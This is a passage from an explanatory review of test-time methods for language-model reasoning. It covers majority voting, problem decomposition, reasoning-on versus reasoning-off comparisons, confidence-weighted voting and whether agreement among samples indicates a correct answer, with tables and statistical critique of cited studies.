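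These experiments didn't include long, easily divided tasks such as SCAN, so they don't settle whether decomposition is worth the computation it uses on such tasks. The illustrative prices above also show that the two methods can be hard to compare at equal cost. One run of least-to-most prompting costs about as much as one and a half chains, which is too few for a useful vote. A 40-sample vote costs as much as about 24 runs of least-to-most prompting, whose answers could also be put to a vote.

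A user could also spend the money on a stronger model. On MATH, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 with early stopping scored 50.0%, using an average of 52 samples per problem, while a single greedy chain from GPT-4 scored 50.4%. GPT-4 was therefore the better choice unless one of its chains cost more than about 52 times as much as one from GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 85.7% with about 15 samples per problem, and one GPT-4 chain scored 87.7%.

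The 2026 results from Saparkhan and colleagues allow a similar comparison between voting and longer reasoning. Averaged over their five benchmarks, a vote over 40 chains from GPT-4o scored 86.3% and used about 76,000 tokens per question. A single chain from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.6% and used about 2,900 tokens, estimated from the total for 40 chains. The vote therefore used roughly 26 times as many tokens for nearly the same accuracy. The two models differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

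## Do models trained to reason still gain from these methods?

Althoubi tested the same models on MATH-500 with reasoning switched on and off. Voting corrected about the same share of errors in both settings, but the models made far fewer errors with reasoning on, so voting raised accuracy less. The evidence on decomposition is less direct, but it suggests that strong models gain much less than weak ones.

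### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights, prompt, sampling settings and grading program the same. Each version answered 1,171 problems eight times at a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the AMC, an easier contest that leads to the AIME. Althoubi also ran two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning training on the same problems to check whether the results were specific to Qwen.

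A vote goes wrong when the wrong samples pile up on one answer, so Althoubi measured how often they coincide. Suppose *n* samples of a problem are wrong, and *n_a* of them give the wrong answer *a*. The collision index is

*C* = Σ_a *n_a*(*n_a* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

This index is the chance that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer. Suppose three of eight samples for Henry's bicycle trip give the correct answer, 25. If the five wrong ones give 40, 40, 35, 35 and 30, the index is (2 + 2) / 20 = 0.2, and 25 wins the vote. If four give 40 and one gives 35, the index is 12 / 20 = 0.6, and 40 wins, even though the same number of samples are correct.

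| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

*Average collision index: reasoning off → reasoning on.*

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, that would happen once in 1,024 times. They aren't fully independent, because all ten come from two models. The evidence is the consistent direction of the differences, since four of the ten are too uncertain to show an increase individually.

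The index covers only problems with at least two wrong samples, and reasoning changes which problems qualify. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B had 103 such problems with reasoning off and 26 with it on. The remaining problems are probably harder, and shared mistakes might be more common on hard problems even without reasoning. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both versions made at least two errors. The index still rose with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems to count, for example from 0.297 to 0.453 on 19 problems from MATH-500.

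This check can't remove mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, a model that reliably finds the true answer appears to repeat the same error, and this happens more often with more accurate models. The matched comparisons used only 12 to 28 problems from each mathematics benchmark, so a few mistakes in the key could affect their results.

Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of different answers, for instance from 542 to 334 on MATH-500 with a 32B model. This is weaker evidence of concentration because the number of wrong samples in the same test also fell, from about 557 to 163. Fewer errors would produce fewer different answers even if they were just as scattered.

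### Why voting removes about the same share of errors

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which a wrong answer could win the vote. When at least half of the usable samples for a problem are correct, the vote is almost always right, however the errors are distributed. Althoubi found that the share of problems below that threshold fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. At 32B, it fell from 78.7% to 13.9% on AIME, but only from 38.8% to 27.3% on GPQA Diamond.

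Voting seemed to work less well with reasoning on for the problems that stayed difficult. When between one and three of the eight samples were correct, Qwen3-32B's vote found the right answer 14.9% of the time with reasoning on and 20.1% with it off. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 6.7% and 13.0%. These drops are consistent with the rise in collisions, but there were too few of these problems to rule out chance.

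The results on the 500 problems of MATH-500 show how the two effects combine:

| Model | Reasoning | Tokens per sample | Errors with one sample | Errors after a vote over eight | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 1,200 | 78 | 53 | 5.0 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 5,251 | 26 | 18 | 1.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 878 | 73 | 51 | 4.4 | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 4,376 | 21 | 15 | 1.2 | 29% |

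Measured in points, voting looks three or more times as useful without reasoning. The average over all eight model versions gives the same impression, with a gain in accuracy of 0.011 for the four with reasoning and 0.035 for the four without. But a model that starts at 96% can gain at most 4 points, while one that starts at 84% can gain 16. If *A_1* is the accuracy with one sample and *A_8* the accuracy of the vote, the share of the available gain is

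(*A_8* − *A_1*) / (1 − *A_1*)

This averages 0.250 for the reasoning versions and 0.249 for the others.

The match is this close partly by luck, because the reasoning versions gained only three to eight problems each and *A_1* depends on a single sample per problem. Starting from the less noisy average accuracy of all eight samples gives shares of about 0.21 and 0.23, which are still close, so the conclusion holds.

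On harder benchmarks the order of the raw gains reversed. The reasoning versions gained 9.2 points on AIME and 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 4.7 and 3.5 for the versions without reasoning. With reasoning off, the Qwen models got nearly four in five AIME problems wrong most of the time, so voting could correct few of them. With reasoning on, the models usually solved many of those problems, and voting is good at correcting occasional errors.

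Judging by the table, turning reasoning on is a better first use of tokens than voting. Eight samples from Qwen3-32B without reasoning used about 7,000 tokens per problem and left 51 errors, while one sample with reasoning used about 4,400 and left 21. Seven more samples with reasoning removed another six errors, using about 2.5 million tokens for each error removed.

### What other recent tests find

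Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*. They tested three open reasoning models with 14 to 32 billion parameters: Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, QwQ-32B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Voting over four samples averaged 71.8% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for one greedy chain.

That average gives each of the three AIME sets, two of which have only 15 problems, the same weight as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. Voting added about 9 points on average on the AIME sets. On GPQA Diamond, it changed the three models' scores by −0.2, +1.4 and +5.0 points. Counting every problem equally cuts the overall gain from 7.3 points to about 3.6. The greedy scores came from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gain. Parascandolo and colleagues' method, which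 gives shorter chains more weight, raised the average to 73.7%, although Althoubi found no weighting scheme that reliably beat a plain vote.

Further samples add little. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, three open reasoning models answered 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026:

| Model | Vote over 8 | Vote over 16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 69.6% |
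| gpt-oss-20b | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.0% | 84.2% |

Doubling the number of samples raised average accuracy from 77.8% to 78.4%. One question is worth two thirds of a percentage point, so the changes for individual models range from less than one question to about five. The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the number of samples did. When Qwen3-30B's answers could overrule the weakest model's vote, the pair reached 83.6% with 24 samples per question, slightly less than Qwen3-30B reached alone with eight.

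Loo (2025) makes the strongest case against voting in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, arguing that its gains no longer justify the extra computation. With 20 samples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA but used about 20 times as many tokens. On MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at about 10 samples and fell slightly after 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, rose from 98% to 99.2% on MATH-500 with 3 samples and to 99.6% with 15.

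Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so its gain of 0.4 points is a single question. Neither that gain nor the slight fall on MATH-500 is distinguishable from chance. Pro's result can be read in the opposite way from how Loo reads it, since the extra samples cut its error rate by four fifths, from 2% to 0.4%. Loo does not give the number of problems for Pro. If there were 250, the errors fell from five to one, which could still be chance, but a fall from ten to two out of 500 would be harder to attribute to chance.

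Loo attributes the falls in accuracy to occasional wrong chains among the samples. A second model read all the chains and picked the most consistent answer. Universal self-consistency, which uses a similar method, also got worse on GSM8K when it had to compare more responses. In a plain vote, a few wrong chains can't outnumber an answer that the model gives nearly every time. The results therefore give good reason not to draw 20 samples for easy problems, but little reason to think that a plain vote would make the answers worse.

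Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-of-Thought*, did count votes, and accuracy fell. They used GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, and compared one answer at temperature 0 with a vote over three samples at 0.7:

| Test | One answer | Vote over three | Price for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 448 questions | 43.9% | 41.4% | $2.28 → $6.75 |
| WinoGrande, 1,267 questions | 87.2% | 87.0% | $1.92 → $5.71 |

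The loss on WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous word refers to, is about 3 questions, and the 2.5-point loss on GPQA is about 11. Both methods answered the same questions, so the proper significance test counts only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. A net loss of 11 would be significant at the usual 5% level only if there were at most 25 such questions. GPT-4o gets most GPQA questions wrong, so changing the temperature and taking a vote could easily change the result on more than 25. Yang and colleagues did not report a significance test for the vote.

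They also voted over three runs of a more elaborate procedure, in which the model reviews and revises its answer. This time accuracy on GPQA rose from 45.9% to 46.7%, while the price rose from $7.46 to $34.21. Both results are compatible with a three-sample vote multiplying the cost but barely changing GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions. Neither shows what would happen with a larger vote or a reasoning model.

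### Parallel reasoning in commercial models

A learned scoring function, unlike a plain vote, can choose an answer that only one sample gave. In OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, the model scored 74% on that year's AIME with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. The scoring function had more samples to choose from than the vote did, so the 10-point difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the scoring function alone.

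Even a perfect selector can't be more accurate than coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample. In the test with 150 contest questions, coverage with 16 samples was 87.7%, and the vote's accuracy was 78.4%. Perfect selection could therefore have corrected 43% of the vote's errors. In the other 57%, none of the samples was correct. In a separate test, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, chose among the weakest model's five most common answers. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of questions and fell by 1.1 on another, so real selectors can fall well short of this limit.

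Laboratories now offer modes that explore several lines of reasoning at once. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a reasoning model that uses parallel thinking and reinforcement learning to test multiple hypotheses at the same time. Its successor, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45.1% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with code execution, and Google credited parallel reasoning for the model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists a score of 84.6% for the February 2026 version on the same benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

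The 53.5-point gap between those last two models can't be credited to parallel reasoning alone, because they come from different versions of Gemini. The two Deep Think versions differ by 39.5 points, although both use parallel reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro are more closely related and differ by 14 points, part of which may come from running code. Google says Deep Think explores several hypotheses together, but this could involve a vote, a trained selector or a model that merges partial ideas.

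OpenAI also offers parallel agents. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a family of three models in July 2026. According to the release notes, which Tabbit reposted, a setting called "ultra" coordinates four agents by default, and OpenAI also tested 16. The setting uses more tokens than a single agent but can return stronger results sooner. OpenAI compared it with a single agent on web research, software security and command-line tasks. Unlike the samples in a vote, coordinated agents can divide the work and use each other's findings.

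These results suggest that the companies consider parallel computation worth using on difficult problems. Because the results are for whole systems, they don't show how much majority voting alone would improve the same models.

### Does splitting a problem still help?

*Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of decomposition on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and code. A model rewrote each problem to list the intermediate goals without giving their answers. Eight models then solved both versions, each in a single output and with the same instruction to reason step by step. Unlike in least-to-most prompting, the models did not answer sub-questions one at a time, so the experiment tests only whether listing the intermediate goals helps.

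| Model | Original | With sub-goals | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 48.9 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 63.0 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 58.8 | 13.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-Flash | 58.4 | 63.2 | 10.6 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.5 | 60.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 62.8 | 64.0 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.4 | 64.4 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.6 | 60.9 | 7.1 | 9.8 |

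*Percentages of all problems. The last two columns follow from the share that each model solved in at least one of the two forms.*

Average accuracy rose from 56.0% to 60.5%, but GPT-4o-mini accounts for more than half of that increase. The four models with the lowest original scores gained 8.9 points on average, and the four with the highest gained 0.2. The strongest models still got more than a third of the original problems wrong, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference. The sub-goals changed many of their results, but made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

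Each model attempted each version only once. Gains of 1.0 to 1.3 points could easily be due to chance, because so many results changed in both directions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss of 2.7 points is harder to explain by chance, though one such result is less surprising among eight models.

The pattern follows the strength of the models, and reasoning training is only one possible cause. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, but Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the Qwen and DeepSeek models had reasoning switched on. No experiment here tests decomposition the way Althoubi tested voting. Madhwal and colleagues' results do fit this pattern, since their strongest models gained almost nothing from a list of sub-questions that people had checked.

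Decomposition may still help strong models on selected problems. Averaged over the eight models, sub-goals raised accuracy by 16.7 points on problems that ask for a choice among options and by 8.7 points on those that involve searching or filtering. Zhang and colleagues turned such patterns into a rule for deciding which of 1,064 new problems to rewrite, and how. The rule also covered two other kinds of rewriting, recasting the task as a different type of problem and removing irrelevant detail. They rewrote only 18.7% of the problems, which raised average accuracy from 61.7% to 63.8%. When GPT-4o chose the rewrites without those patterns, average accuracy was 60.0%, lower than with no rewriting. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rule raised accuracy from 66.9% to 68.1%, while GPT-4o's choices without the rule lowered it to 64.9%.

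## Does agreement among samples show that an answer is right?

A vote produces an answer and a level of agreement, which is easily taken for the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. But later studies of harder questions found many wrong answers that nearly all the samples shared.

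### Choosing questions and choosing answers

A confidence score can help a user decide which questions to trust a model on, or which of several answers to one question to pick. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) show that a score can be good for the first purpose and useless for the second. In their example, a hypothetical model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If every answer to an easy question scores 0.95 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because each score matches the share of answers that are right. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so the scores can't help a user choose between them.

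The answer that wins the vote has the largest share of samples by definition, so agreement can never be a reason for choosing a different answer. It can only help a user decide whether to accept the winning answer, draw more samples or check the answer some other way.

### Most questions get worse, but the average improves

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, published in August 2026 and revised in October, Bahuguna measured the effect of voting on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The study used two models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3-8B (8 billion). Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question and compared a vote over them with a single sample.

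| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one sample | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy with a vote over 64 | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Questions on which voting lowered the chance of a correct answer | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Biology (19 questions) | 36.8% | 42.1% |
| Chemistry (93 questions) | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Physics (86 questions) | 50.0% | 67.4% |

Voting raised average accuracy even though it lowered accuracy on most questions, because the gains on the others were larger. Let *p* be the chance that one sample is correct. With many samples, the vote almost always picks the most likely answer, so accuracy on a question falls from *p* to nearly 0 if that answer is wrong and rises to nearly 1 if it is right. With four options, a wrong answer can be the most likely only if *p* is at most 50%, while the correct answer can be the most likely with *p* just over 25%. Accuracy on a question can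 therefore fall by up to 50 points or rise by up to 75. In the experiment, the largest losses were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 70 and 66.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of six questions correctly, and its most common answer to each is wrong. On each of four other questions, it has a 60% chance of being correct. A single sample is right 36% of the time on average. A vote over many samples gets the four right and the six wrong, which raises accuracy to 40% but removes the 20% chance of a correct answer on each of the six.

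The rates of harm are less alarming than they sound, because a fall from 2% to zero counts as much as a fall of 47 points. Nearly every question with a wrong modal answer therefore counts as harmed, unless the model never gives the right answer. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, so a high rate was almost inevitable. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that knew nothing but slightly favoured one option on each question would have a wrong modal answer about three quarters of the time, so Llama's 65.7% is unsurprising. Qwen's results are better evidence, but only about small models on one difficult benchmark.

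Chemistry had the highest rate for both models, and Bahuguna offers no explanation for that. The biology rates represent only seven and eight questions.

### Why agreement did not identify the bad votes

A user who knew on which questions voting would reduce accuracy could take a single sample for those. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would raise accuracy to 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama, although Bahuguna estimates that the achievable figures are several points lower. Two gates were designed to make this choice without the key.

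The agreement gate draws eight samples and returns the shared answer if at least six agree. Otherwise, it takes a vote over 64 samples. It scored 0.368 and 0.312, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64, while using about 40 and 46 samples per question. The gate therefore saved computation but prevented hardly any errors. Part of the reason is that both routes return the most common answer, even when it is wrong. Agreement also poorly predicted which of the most common answers were wrong.

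| Agreement | Qwen: questions | Qwen: correct | Llama: questions | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

In the highest group, Qwen's answers were right only slightly more than half the time. Llama's answers were right less often in the highest group than in the lowest, though with 35 questions that small difference could be chance.

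Bahuguna leaves the weakness of agreement unexplained. Althoubi suggests that agreement fails because reasoning concentrates a model's errors, but neither of these models was trained to reason. Another part of Althoubi's paper may help more. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit what any confidence score can achieve. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. Its accuracy is *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*, so

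*K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Researchers often judge a score by its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Since nothing in the output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one, the AUROC can't exceed

*K*/*a* + ½(1 − *K*)*c*/*a*

Llama's vote accuracy of 0.313 with four options gives a *K* of 8.4% and a limit of 0.63. About 73% of its correct answers would be guesses. Qwen's limit is 0.71. These limits are best cases because they assume that guesses can be distinguished from other answers, and a model that consistently favors wrong answers does worse.

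Agreement was a much better sign of a correct answer on MATH-500, where a guess is rarely right. With eight samples from the Qwen3 models Althoubi tested, agreement had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues' result on GSM8K fits this pattern, so the form of the answer seems to matter a great deal.

### Confidence measured in the wrong place

Bahuguna's other gate used token entropy, which is low when the model gives most of the probability to one next token. The gate averaged the entropy over four complete samples. If the average was low, it returned the most common answer among the four, and otherwise it took a vote over 64 samples.

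This failed because the answer barely affected the average entropy. A chain had about 602 tokens, and only one was the answer letter. The average was 0.2232 with that token and 0.2237 without it, so the gate mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

Bahuguna then examined the answer token in Qwen's samples. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median odds of the chosen letter over the next most likely one were about 780 million to one, probably because the reasoning already determines the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

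The same measurement is a real example of the distinction Taubenfeld and colleagues drew. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had a very large margin at the answer token. Among samples for the same question, correct ones had such a margin 1.4 percentage points less often than wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin therefore helped slightly in predicting which questions the model got right, but Bahuguna found no evidence that it helped in choosing among samples for the same question.

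### Agreement on a letter

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond. The first two rows cover one set of questions and the last two cover another.

| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Votes that were correct | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
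|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no chain of thought requested | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, no chain of thought requested | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no chain of thought requested | 80% | 52% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than the smaller model's but were no more accurate, and 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. That figure overstates the problem for standard self-consistency, which relies on varied chains of thought, because the models were not prompted to write any. Prompting for them reduced the smaller model's error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%, which is still far too high to accept such answers unchecked.

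Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding later fixed the model versions and repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement at the same accuracy.

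Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding took 48 questions and drew 50 samples for each with the options in their original order and in two random orders. A model that can identify the right answer should still choose it when its letter changes. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1-mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% or 16% of the time, whatever it contained, instead of the expected 25% or so.

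Shuffling lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The confidence intervals overlap even for the larger drop, so the loss of accuracy is less certain than the position effect. But a tendency to avoid one letter affects every sample in the same way, so voting can't remove it.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases in which every sample gives the same wrong answer. They took a model's greedy answers to trivia and science questions, drew 15 more samples for each wrong one, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

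Semantic entropy measures agreement among free-text answers after grouping them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. A language model trained to recognise implication can test this. Semantic entropy is then −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the samples.

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. If three of five samples share one meaning and the other two each have their own, the entropy is 0.95, a high value that suggests the answer may be wrong. If all five share one meaning, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, whether they are all right or all wrong. Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other ways of detecting errors on four models and two sets of questions.

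| Detection method | AUROC on other errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal values | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because these errors were selected for having samples that all agreed, and few correct answers could look more certain than that. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't count agreement and still got worse. Adding a classifier trained on a second model's internal values raised the range in the last column to 0.81–0.93.

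A second model helps because it may not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer only 9.6% of the time. Ding found much more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Of 46 GPQA questions, both models got the same 15 wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice the number expected by chance. The two figures measure different things, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from, while Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right and allowed any wrong answer. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence on multiple-choice questions than on open ones.

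More accurate models still make such errors. Bahuguna cites tests on financial questions in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about 90% of the time. However, 60% of their wrong answers were at least 80% consistent across reworded versions of the question, so about 6% of all their answers were both wrong and highly consistent. Accepting only highly consistent answers would therefore lower the error rate from about 10% to 6% at best.

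### Giving some samples more weight

Confidence-weighted voting is meant to let a correct answer win even when it is in the minority. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' version, the model gives each of its samples a confidence score. The softmax turns these scores into weights, as it turns token scores into probabilities, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. This softmax has its own temperature, separate from the one used for sampling. A very high setting makes the weights equal, as in a plain vote, and one near zero gives almost all the weight to the most confident sample. Suppose three samples for Henry's bicycle trip give 40 and two give the correct answer, 25. If each correct sample weighs twice as much as each wrong one, 25 wins by four to three.

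Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four confidence scores on nine models and four benchmarks. The third column below shows how often a correct sample scored higher than a wrong one for the same question. The last column compares a confidence-weighted vote over ten samples with a plain vote of the same accuracy, and shows how many fewer samples the weighted vote needed.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Correct sample scored higher | Samples saved |
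|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| The model's rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average probability of the sample's tokens | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the verdict "1" | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated confidence score was the least useful for weighting votes. With the most useful score, ten weighted samples were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted samples on average. For the same number of samples, weighting improved accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, for example from 70% to 70.8%.

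DeepConf, the method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, proposed, discards the least confident chains before the vote. It needs no self-assessment, because it uses the probabilities of the *k* most likely tokens at each position:

*C* = −(1/*k*) Σ_j log *p_j*

*C* is high when one token has nearly all the probability, since the other candidates then have tiny probabilities. One version averages *C* over the last 2,048 tokens of each chain, keeps the 10% of chains with the highest averages (about 51 out of 512 samples, for example) and takes a weighted vote among them.

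This version beat the plain vote in 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark and lost in 3. It gained about 2.3 percentage points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 14.3. The largest gain, from 69.6% to 83.9% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, was on a contest with 30 problems, so it amounts to about four problems. The headline result, a rise from 97.0% to 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, amounts to about one problem. Fu and colleagues repeated each vote 64 times, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't increase the number of test problems.

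Filtering produced nearly all of the gain. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 chains and only weighted them by average confidence, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that with 128 samples, DeepConf-style methods barely changed the vote unless they discarded 90% of the chains, and that this filtering worked less well than in the original tests. DeepConf can also stop generating a chain as soon as its confidence drops. On the 2025 AIME, this cut GPT-OSS-120B's token use by 85% without lowering its accuracy.

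### Training a program to choose

A reranker learns to order candidate answers by training on questions with known answers. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small reranker on five features of each candidate: its length, its votes relative to those of the most popular answer, how close its meaning is to the centre of all the answers, how coherent the steps in its reasoning chains are, and how many intermediate points those chains share.

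In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Stephen King was named in 47 samples and Dean Koontz, the correct author, in 42. A plain vote returns King, but a reranker can choose Koontz if features other than the vote count outweigh King's five-vote lead.

With 99 samples, the reranker raised accuracy by a relative 6.8% on PopQA (a set of questions about people and things), 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH-500, or about two or three percentage points each. Its accuracy also depended on its training data. Averaged over different numbers of samples, it scored 59.8% on MATH-500 after training on mathematics, but 49.9% after training on HotpotQA.

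### A test of 280 combinations

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. Six methods each used one confidence signal, and the seventh combined all six in a trained selector. That makes 280 comparisons with a plain vote. At the usual 5% level, about 14 of them would look significant by chance if no method had any effect. Only five were significant, and none remained so after correction for the number of tests.

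The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the other disagreements, weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. On benchmarks outside its training data, the trained selector was no better than agreement alone at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is consistent with the reranker's poor transfer to MATH-500.

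This is consistent with the gains that Taubenfeld and colleagues report. Althoubi's benchmarks had 83 to 500 problems, too few to detect a 1% improvement in a single comparison, while Taubenfeld and colleagues used benchmarks with 1,320 to 5,761 questions. Together, the results suggest that weighting by confidence helps only slightly, if at all. Althoubi did not test filtering, which accounted for DeepConf's larger gains, and eight samples would be too few to keep only the top 10%.

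### Rewriting the end of each chain

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, use a signal that Althoubi did not test. They cut each chain after 75% of its tokens, have the model write a new ending, and give more weight to an answer that appears again. In all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four benchmarks, correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science olympiad questions, correct answers reappeared 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%.

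Such a difference can change which answer wins. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the correct one with probability *p*, and the rates at which correct and wrong answers reappear are *r_C* and *r_W*. When the two endings of a chain disagree, they give each answer the same weight and cancel out. Only repeated answers decide the vote, so with enough samples the correct one wins if

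*p* *r_C* > (1 − *p*) *r_W*, or *p* > *r_W* / (*r_C* + *r_W*)

At the rates above, the correct answer needs a probability of about 25% instead of 50%. But those rates are averages, and on some questions a wrong answer may reappear as reliably as a correct one.

Among samples for the same question, this signal had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.80 and was the best one tested in 15 of the 20 combinations. On the olympiad questions with GPT-OSS-120B, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.57 for DeepConf's end-of-chain score. The weighted vote typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens to match the accuracy at which a plain vote levelled off. The weighted vote still can't correct an error that appears in every sample and every new ending.

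## What can a user in a technical field check besides agreement?

A user can still find an error shared by every sample by reading the model's reasoning, running the answer through a verifier, or redoing part of the work another way. The available checks depend on the field. Software often comes with tests and mathematics has proof checkers, but medicine rarely has an equivalent of either.

### Does the written reasoning reflect how the model got its answer?

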